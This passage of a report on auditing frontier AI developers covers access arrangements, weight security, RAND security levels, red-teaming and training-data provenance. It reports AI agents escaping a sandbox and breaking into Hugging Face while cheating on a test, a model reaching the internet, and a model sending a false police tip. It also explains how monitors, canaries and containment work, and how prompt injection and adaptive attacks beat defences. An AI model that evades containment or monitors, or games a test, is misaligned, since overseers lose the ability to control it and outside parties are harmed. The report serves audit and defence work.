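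As of the second half of 2026, no published audit appears to carry an AAL-2 rating. A confidential audit may have reached that level, or a public one may have met the description without using the label. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute plans pilot audits but is not trying to become the auditor. Several of the framework's contributors work for organisations that sell or carry out assessments and would gain from demand for deeper ones. That is a reason to treat the recommended minimums with some caution, though it does not affect the logic of the levels.

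### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues devised the levels partly to rule out abstraction errors, which means judging a whole company by one part. For an audit of security and training data, the most dangerous of these errors is what they call a boundary mismatch.

The coding assistant's public interface might have strong authentication, limits on the number of queries and constant monitoring for abuse, while the weights sit next to the training data on a server that any contractor's laptop can reach. An auditor who tests only the interface would rightly approve it, but would miss the exposed server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the interface's protections, and an intruder who edits the training data can corrupt the answers customers receive without using the interface. Brundage and colleagues write that thieves have stolen AI research from at least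 two frontier companies, and they expect that there are other cases the public does not know about.

The same mistake can take three other forms. One is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the flagship model but misses a riskier one, such as a version the developer fine-tuned for a single customer on data nobody vetted. Another is configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same but the software around them changes, such as when someone loosens a filter or gives the model access to a new tool. Finally, components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out a harmful task when another program feeds it the task in small steps.

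Aircraft makers learned long ago to look for system-level faults, and aerospace auditors have to test the whole system for them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its opening example. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing updated control software without adequate review and without preparing pilots for its errors. AI researchers often don't test at the system level. The paper cites a study of software for diagnosing skin cancer that was presented as a study of whole systems but measured only the models.

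Auditing an entire company is slow and expensive. A narrow audit can still be worth having if the auditors state its limits in their report, for example, "We tested the public interface and did not examine where the weights are stored."

### The auditor as a way in

If an auditor holds a copy of the weights, thieves have a second place to steal them from, and a small non-profit auditor may be easier to break into than the developer. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safety measures, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists. Google supported their project and developers took part in its workshops, so the list partly reflects companies' concerns, though those concerns may still be valid.

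Even partial access can reveal a lot of sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. Someone who has tested a model's filters knows how to get around them. An evaluator who works for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Training data may include licensed books or personal information that privacy law does not allow the developer to share, but no check of the data requires changing it, so developers can at least refuse auditors write access.

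The oldest remedy is on-site review. After a background check, auditors read documents in a guarded room, often on the company's own monitored computers. The company has to find staff to escort them and answer their questions. Recording everything auditors type helps protect the company's secrets, but it also shows the company how they test its models. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot watch the auditors' tests, because otherwise it could train its models to pass them.

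Under tiered access, each auditor sees only what a task requires, through an account that expires when the work ends. Financial firms use a similar arrangement in mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files and stays out of decisions that those files could influence. Tiered access limits what a stolen password exposes, but if one specialist sees the data and another sees the access logs, neither may notice that an unexplained change to the data happened on the night of an unexplained login. Someone on the audit team therefore needs access to both.

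Developers can also let auditors test a model's internals without giving them the weights. One way is a programming interface that accepts the auditor's analysis and returns only the results. Another is a secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that protects the data inside it from the machine's other users and its operator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that no customer uses. Charnock and colleagues complain that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

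A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. It could show, for example, that no file in a dataset came from a list of banned websites. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. A proof also covers only the statement chosen in advance, so it cannot reveal the unexpected problems that auditors often find while looking for something else.

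Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risks with techniques from other industries. They argue that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence for deeper access, because companies have so far volunteered mostly for shallow access. Brundage and colleagues offer a firmer rule from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Security can be a fair reason for a company to keep model weights on its premises, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse an on-site review as well.

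### Who pays, and who may speak

Access usually depends on the company's goodwill, so an auditor who publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. Brundage and colleagues therefore think it is not enough for payment to be independent of the result. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and audit firms to avoid relying on one client for too much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, but not lead the audit.

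Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition, that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the fee, but its interest in selling services with Anthropic is harder to dismiss. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

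Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which an auditor interviewing staff there would have to take into account whatever the reason for the dismissals.

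Publication terms also matter. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 saw early checkpoints before release, but worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval to publish that work. They could publish freely on tests they ran independently on the released model, which any customer could also test.

### What assessors have examined so far

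Much of the research literature proposes ways to audit AI systems. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024 for work on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. Of these, 65.5 per cent outlined or proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, with more than 28 approaches among them. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly omitted the auditor's position and qualifications.

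The 58 documents aimed to assess 33 qualities. The most common was technical performance, which appeared in 69 per cent of the documents, and security was not among the top ten. Although 88 per cent of the documents dealt with data or other inputs, an audit can examine data for bias or formatting errors without checking whether anyone has tampered with it. The review covers one branch of AI auditing and nothing after 2024, so its percentages should not be applied to the whole field.

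Assessments of frontier models have had a different gap. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and that assessments focused on what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute had assessed 30 models in two years, in areas that Hurel and colleagues call security-critical. A "cyber evaluation" of a model normally measures how well the model can attack computers and does not measure how well its developer defends its own computers.

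During that period, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since worked on several other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Independent audits remained far from standard, however. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but found that the big developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

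In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also shares Banerjee and Aarne's worry that a model might tamper with the training of its successor. It proposes placing outside evaluators within AI companies, with the access of an employee.

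On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. They can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

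Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models. They get the relevant code and datasets and can query checkpoints. Their access is limited, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

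The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to more. His reading is fair, since employees do not normally need an agreed list of claims before they look at something. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers should at least be able to tell which questions it could not pursue.

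Apollo's pilot resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but its scope is much narrower because AAL-2 also examines the company's wider practices and includes interviews with security staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building such evaluations around attempts to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. This makes the findings precise, but a developer that helps choose the claims can steer assessors away from the weak ones.

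| Assessment | Subject | Security of weights and systems | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic (2025) | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Not the main subject | Not the main subject |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Possible with this access; no separate audit announced | Possible with this access; no separate audit announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Not a stated aim | Relevant datasets, to see whether training encourages subversion |
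| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring of models, not protection of weights | Not a stated aim |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which a Transluce team spends six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. A test can capture such behaviour very well even if the model was trained on poisoned data. To check for poisoning, an assessor would also need the developer's data acquisition records, the hashes from the day of collection, and an agreement that puts both within the scope of the assessment.

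## Checking the security of the systems that build and run the model

Acquisition records and hashes are only as trustworthy as the computers that store them. An intruder who controls those computers could rewrite the records to match altered data, or copy the model's weights. An auditor therefore has to examine the developer's storage, training machines and staff accounts, the software that links them, and the servers that handle customer requests.

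The auditor lists the assets, identifies who can access them, tests whether each safeguard would work if everyone followed the rules, and then tests whether it did work throughout the audit period. Any asset left off the list goes unchecked in the later steps, so perfect records for the main weight store give little assurance if a second copy of the weights sits on an unlisted server.

### Listing the assets

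The maker of the coding assistant might hand over a list of its datasets, training code and final weights. The auditor must then find what the list leaves out, such as old checkpoints, backups, copies that researchers made for an experiment, and the passwords and keys that give access to the rest. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from RAND (2024), describes 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, including finding an extra copy with weaker protection.

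The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, so the auditor can ask for a search of the company's storage for very large files and compare the results with the list. Training data is harder to track because a few thousand stolen or altered documents fit on a memory stick.

Accounts belong on the list too. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue their "non-human identities", the accounts and keys that programs use to log in to other programs. A backup program, for example, may be able to read every checkpoint the company has saved, but it won't appear on a list of employees with access. Saul also advises companies to map how data flows through training, customers' requests and feedback.

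### Who can reach the weights

For each asset, the auditor works out which people, programs and suppliers can read, change or delete it. The auditor starts with the written policy, then looks for access the policy doesn't list. For example, if the policy gives 12 engineers access to the model's weights, but 30 other administrators can add themselves to that group, 42 people can access the weights. Anyone who can edit the backup program probably can too.

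Experts disagree about how many people should have access to the weights. Some of the more than 30 whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND instead proposes giving most staff an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. An auditor should therefore count the people who can use the weights separately from those who can copy them.

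How long people keep access matters as much as how many people have it. An engineer who needs the weights for one afternoon may keep permission to read them for years, which security specialists call a standing privilege. OpenAI cut back such privileges in its research systems in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An auditor could check this claim by comparing permissions from before and after the change.

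### Is the safeguard well designed?

Suppose the company requires two people to approve any new access to the weights. Before reviewing any approvals, the auditor asks how the rule works. The software might block access until the second person agrees, or it might only record that the second approval is missing. One employee might be able to both submit a request and approve it, or an administrator might have an emergency route that skips approval.

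The auditor can check some of this harmlessly by asking an engineer to request access to a dummy file and then try to approve the request alone. If the software allows it, the safeguard has a design fault, even if the past year's approvals were all correct.

The auditor also needs to check the logs. A useful log of access to the weights records reading and copying as well as changes, and the people whose actions it records cannot edit it. Write-once storage can prevent such edits because it accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended it for the records of what its AI agents do. To test a log, the auditor can have somebody copy a marked dummy file, look for the entry, and time how long it takes anyone on the security team to ask about it.

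Several safeguards can share one weakness. If an action needs two approvals and both approvers log in through the same system, an intruder who controls that system can supply both. RAND asks for four independent layers of security against ordinary operations by capable states, and eight against their most determined efforts. An auditor should therefore count the layers and check whether a single weakness could defeat several of them.

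### Did it work all year?

A well-designed safeguard can still fail because people are busy. SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about security at service companies, come in two types. A Type I report covers the design of the safeguards on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a Type II report if the developer has one.

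There are usually too many events for a person to examine them all, so the auditor takes a sample. Suppose the company made 2,000 changes to access rights last year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds a proper approval for each.

If a share *p* of all the changes were faulty, the chance that one random pick would look fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* picks would all look fine is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor looks for the fault rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

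*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 25 changes examined and no fault found, the upper limit on the fault rate is 11.3 per cent, so more than 200 of the 2,000 changes could still be faulty. Examining 60 changes without finding a fault lowers the limit to 4.9 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent takes 299. A single fault among the first 25 would raise the limit to about 17.6 per cent.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws at random from a complete list and recognises any fault in the sample, but an auditor can rarely tell that somebody approved a request without reading it. The sample also has to cover the whole year, since 25 changes from December would not show that someone switched off a safeguard for a month in spring.

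Sampling suits routine faults because a manager who skips approvals will usually skip many of them. But an intruder may need to make only one change, and a sample of 60 from the 2,000 changes has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, the paperwork may be in order, because a determined intruder has good reason to forge it. If the intruder bypasses the approval system entirely, the change will not be in the records being sampled.

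To find unauthorized access to the model's weights, an auditor can have a program compare every account that can currently reach them with every approval on file. This catches access that nobody approved, but not access that an intruder's accomplice approved. It also misses accounts created and deleted between checks, so the program needs the log of changes as well as the current list. Red-teaming covers some of the remaining gaps, since skilled testers look for routes that the company never thought to record.

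### Software and model files from outside

Developers depend on software libraries, cloud services and pretrained models made by others. The auditor asks for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's outside components and their versions, and compares it with what is installed on the training machines. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to sample the tickets for known security flaws and check that the fixes were applied on time.

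Delaying software updates is dangerous. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores other people's passwords. Its breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. An audit limited to company machines would have missed that computer.

Model files need a separate check because some formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The auditor checks which formats the developer accepts, whether the developer scans downloaded files, and whether it first opens new files on an isolated machine. A valid signature on the file doesn't rule out hidden behaviour in the model.

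### Insiders

RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious one. Outsiders can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired. RAND recommends that a company defending against capable states run an advanced insider-threat programme, occasionally test employees' integrity, and vet investors and others with influence over the company.

Some of this leaves records that an auditor can examine. The auditor can compare personnel records with the access system's records to find any delay between people leaving and their accounts being closed. The auditor can also check who closed past alerts about unusual downloads and why. Alerts about senior people are particularly informative, because if the head of security can close alerts about their own activity, the programme does not cover the person best placed to evade it.

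An engineer who handles the weights every day can misuse them without doing anything unusual, so monitoring will probably miss it. Stronger remedies, such as constant supervision, are unpopular. RAND found that the measures most disruptive to productivity, collaboration and company culture were also the most disputed. An audit can establish whether a company has made insider theft difficult and likely to leave traces, but not whether everyone is loyal.

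### Incident response

A company's written plan for a break-in usually looks fine, so the auditor should ask for the timings from the last drill and a list of what went wrong, or ask the company to run another. In a drill for the coding assistant, the auditor might announce at two in the morning that somebody is copying the weights, then check who answers, whether that person has the authority to shut down a server that customers are using, and how long the response takes. Saul advises companies to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking the service and how much harm doing nothing would cause.

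AI agents complicate these plans. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the findings of a NIST workshop on the subject, which more than 400 people attended in May 2026. Disconnecting an infected machine, a standard first step, may not stop an agent that has accounts on other services, so the company may also have to cancel the agent's passwords and keys. Investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently to the same situation, so they depend on what the company recorded at the time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response to cover AI.

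The auditor then checks that the repairs promised after earlier incidents and findings were made and tested, and treats a ticket marked "closed" as weak evidence that they were.

### RAND's five security levels

A safeguard that stops an amateur may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, so RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
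|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Up to $1 billion |

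RAND also lists the measures it thinks an organisation needs for each level. At SL4, the organisation must use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted or sealed off even while a chip is using them, and have its own testers try to steal the weights. At SL5, it must keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when using them to serve customers, and escort everyone who enters the room where they are stored.

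The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3's measures would stop anybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations. An auditor can confirm that the listed measures are in place, but must rely on expert judgement about whether they would stop the attackers they are designed to stop.

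The levels are also limited to the theft of weights, so a company could meet a high level without protecting its training data from tampering. Still, tight access rules and good logs make both theft and tampering harder.

Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. If a company has SL4 encryption but only SL2 checks on its staff, its security is roughly SL2 against an attacker willing to bribe an employee.

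### Where the leading developers stand

No leading developer appears to have published an independent assessment that places it at a particular RAND security level. The public evidence is mainly companies' own plans and claims, and what their security incidents revealed.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drawn up with frontier developers and government partners, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and warns that this requires starting now. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne described the implementation of RAND's framework as incomplete.

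Google DeepMind recommends security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, according to the blog AI Lab Watch. The highest applies once AI does nearly all of the company's AI research without people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which the company says it adopted the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures, so an auditor could not fail the company for lacking a measure on RAND's list. AI Lab Watch complains that the levels are only recommendations and that nobody outside the company can hold it to them.

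Anthropic says it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard's aim, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that several security blunders at the company over three months showed a low security baseline. Neither this commentator's opinion nor the company's description of its own standard is a neutral assessment.

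OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company protects its models under the EU Code of Practice and California law, but its actions in August 2026 are more revealing. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI raised the security requirements for its research systems that month, and that by mid-August only some of the training and testing of its Astra model met them. Many other jobs stayed paused while engineers moved them to safer systems. Halting valuable work suggests that OpenAI took the new requirements seriously, and also that much of its research had been running on systems that didn't meet them.

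Verification may stay weak as long as it is voluntary. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four options for AI. Under an industry certificate, an outside assessor would audit developers periodically, but the standards might be lenient to attract companies. Under the legally binding option, which Mitch and colleagues expect to cost the industry the most, compliance checks would include in-person inspections and government break-in tests. Voluntary collaboration could also give developers more access to government tests, but would not require them to take part. Government tests matter for SL4 and SL5 because a commercial team can't easily imitate a state with a stock of secret software flaws.

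### Attacking the running system

Testers attack the coding assistant to see how it reacts to a hostile customer or a malicious web page, because access lists and logs cannot show this. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that developers run such tests and act on the findings, but auditors still have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

In one kind of test, testers manipulate the input, such as the wording of a request, to make a model break its rules. They report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the forbidden result. An assistant that refuses every request would get the best possible score, zero, so the auditor also needs to know the share of legitimate requests it refused.

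Testers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the system reads for a user. For example, the coding assistant might open a file that contains a planted instruction and follow it instead of the user's request. Testers measure the share of tasks in which the assistant follows the planted instruction and the share of ordinary tasks that it still completes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against these two kinds of attack. For most of the defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

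The gap arose because a developer can tune its system to a fixed set of attacks, and may do so unintentionally if the examples circulate online and end up in the training data. Real attackers study the defence and change their approach when an attack fails. They can also keep trying, and an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The auditor should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they had, and whether they could change tactics between attempts.

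Extraction tests measure how much of its training data a model reveals. Testers can take passages from the training data and count how many the model reproduces word for word. They need the data, or a reliable copy, to confirm a match. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books they tested, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. An average over all the books would have hidden those few. A fixed list of prompts can also miss memorised passages, which for a coding assistant might include a customer's password, because a passage that doesn't appear in response to one prompt may appear in response to another.

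The remaining attack is to copy the model by querying it. RAND distinguishes model extraction from distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers. Testers measure how closely the copy matches the original on new questions, and how many queries it took. RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific attacks are, and disagreed about whether limits on a model's output would help. In February 2026, Anthropic accused other AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges. Because a limit that stops one account may not stop thousands, testers who use a single account would learn little about how well a model is protected against such a campaign.

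### When the developer's own agents get out

Most of the safeguards above keep attackers away from the model, but in 2026 several developers found that they also had to contain it.

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing agents without their usual restrictions in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agents escaped through a software flaw. On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training reached the internet because of an error in the network settings and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account.

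Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause, a misunderstanding with a partner that left its test machines on the live internet. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The article puts the true number at more than 80. ITPro reports that California's attorney general also cites 80 incidents, but in a lawsuit against OpenAI alone. Such totals are a poor way to compare developers until people agree on what to count.

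These cases gave auditors a reason to check containment, the safeguards that keep an agent within its assigned environment and task. The Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 steps on agents began with the model's own defences, such as refusals and output filters. Those would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had removed the usual restrictions for the test. The steps an auditor follows for any other safeguard would have been more useful. For example, a list of the connections of Anthropic's test machines would have shown that they were connected to the internet.

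### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The three agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov explains.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The National Law Review describes the system as the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as it is in an ordinary security incident. Events that came close count as near-misses. An auditor can therefore ask for the company's list of control incidents and near-misses, and its reason for classifying each event as one or the other.

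The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices that cover incidents from preparation to public reporting. Developers should give agents only the access their task needs, let them connect only to approved addresses, and assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up. Senior managers have to be satisfied with the risk before a training run starts. Organisations should also have independent auditors assess their controls, monitoring and detection.

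Much of the advice on detection is about the monitors. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs, and developers should attack the monitors to test them. Developers can also place "canaries", which set off an alarm when touched, in areas that agents have no permission to enter. An auditor can trigger one and time the response.

After an incident, the developer should preserve the weights, the logs and records of the actions that its safeguards blocked. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family, presumably because related models may miss the same things. Before restarting, the developer should check that the monitors and shutdown switches work and that the new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Training needs extra care at this point because a poorly handled recovery could reward the model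 for what it did or teach it to hide the behaviour better.

### Auditing containment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a developer contains its models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Each model runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models constantly try to escape this containment.

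Such attacks have already exposed weaknesses at OpenAI. After July, the company closed most of the routes to the internet but kept a few for measurements, logging and logins. Its agents then found flaws in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An auditor who had accepted the short list of approved connections as proof of containment would have been wrong. The tests are also risky, and the October practices advise using AI for them only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

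OpenAI also replayed the record of the July incident with its new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what the incident looked like when it built the system, so the replay has the weakness of any test against a fixed attack. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had scripted it. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet by then.

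A central switch can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. The switch is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. An auditor should time the whole sequence from the first forbidden action to the last output, since a fast switch helps little if nobody notices the problem for an hour. Under OpenAI's rules for its more capable models, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity being monitored, so an auditor should also check that nobody has quietly reduced it to save money.

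All these figures come from OpenAI. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring may provide an outside check. Logs from the systems that agents break into can also provide evidence, because neither the agents nor their developer writes them. The TechRadar article recommends that companies keep such logs and treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim. It also reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government website there.

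The article criticises the October practices for what they leave out, including the victims. A more important gap for an audit of training data is that the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by hidden instructions or a deliberately planted backdoor, because they count those actions as instructed. When an investigation begins, nobody may know why the agent acted as it did. If the coding assistant starts sending customers' files to an unfamiliar address, the cause could be a goal it picked up in training, a sentence in a file it read an hour earlier, or a document somebody planted in its training data two years ago. To rule out the planted document, investigators have to trace where the training data came from.

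## Tracing where the training data came from

A provenance record describes how each document reached the training set, which investigators need to know when they suspect that a document was planted. The developer has to write the record when collecting the data, because web pages change, suppliers close and engineers forget where files came from. Auditors also use these records when no problem is suspected, to test claims such as "all our code came from public repositories with open licences".

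### What a provenance record contains

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) use "data provenance" to mean a dataset's sourcing, creation and licensing history, as well as characteristics such as language and topic. An auditor worried about tampering cares most about who could have added something to the data, and when. The table shows possible entries for the imaginary coding assistant.

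| Field | Example entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Full address of each page or file | Look for an independent copy |
| Date of collection | 9 March 2026, 14:02 UTC | Check whether the page was compromised at that moment |
| Licence | Link to the terms as they stood that day | Compare them with the author's own statement |
| Collector | Version of the download program, and the account that ran it | Find out who else could use the account |
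| Processing steps | Removal of duplicates, then filter version 12 | Rerun the steps and compare the output |
| Labelling supplier | Name of the firm, contract number, subcontractors | Ask the firm for its delivery log |
| Generating model, for synthetic data | Name, version and prompt | Examine that model's own records |

Vague entries can make a record that looks complete useless. In the catalogue that Mahari and colleagues built, the "time of collection" is the dataset's publication date. That is good enough for studying licensing trends, but not for finding out whether a developer copied a page while it was malicious.

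Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, also want the record to cover the people, processes and systems involved at each stage, including the cleaning scripts. If the developer keeps the raw data and the scripts, the auditor can repeat the cleaning instead of having to trust that it was done.

The NSA recommends keeping the record in a signed, write-once database. If an engineer permanently crops an image, for example, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

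Even then, the auditor should look for outside evidence to support the record, because the developer wrote it. An invoice, a supplier's delivery log or a copy of the page in a public web archive would be enough.

### What a program can check

The datasheet, the oldest of the common formats, contains answers to set questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how to use it. People have to read datasheets one at a time, which is a problem when a model learns from hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore designed the Data Provenance Card, a structured file that a program can search, filter and join to other cards when a developer merges datasets.

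The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards with fixed fields for a dataset's source, its history and its permitted uses. Two other formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, grew out of the software bill of materials and now have fields for models and datasets.

| Format | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
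|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Little beyond whether the document exists | Nearly everything |
| Data Provenance Card | Licence categories, sources and creators across many datasets | Whether the licence is really the author's |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Missing fields; permitted uses, if the entries follow the standard's categories | Whether the stated origin is true |
| SPDX | Missing fields; a file's hash, if recorded; links from a model to its datasets | Whether the list of datasets is complete |
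| CycloneDX | Missing fields; a file's hash, if recorded; links from a model to its datasets | Whether the list of datasets is complete |

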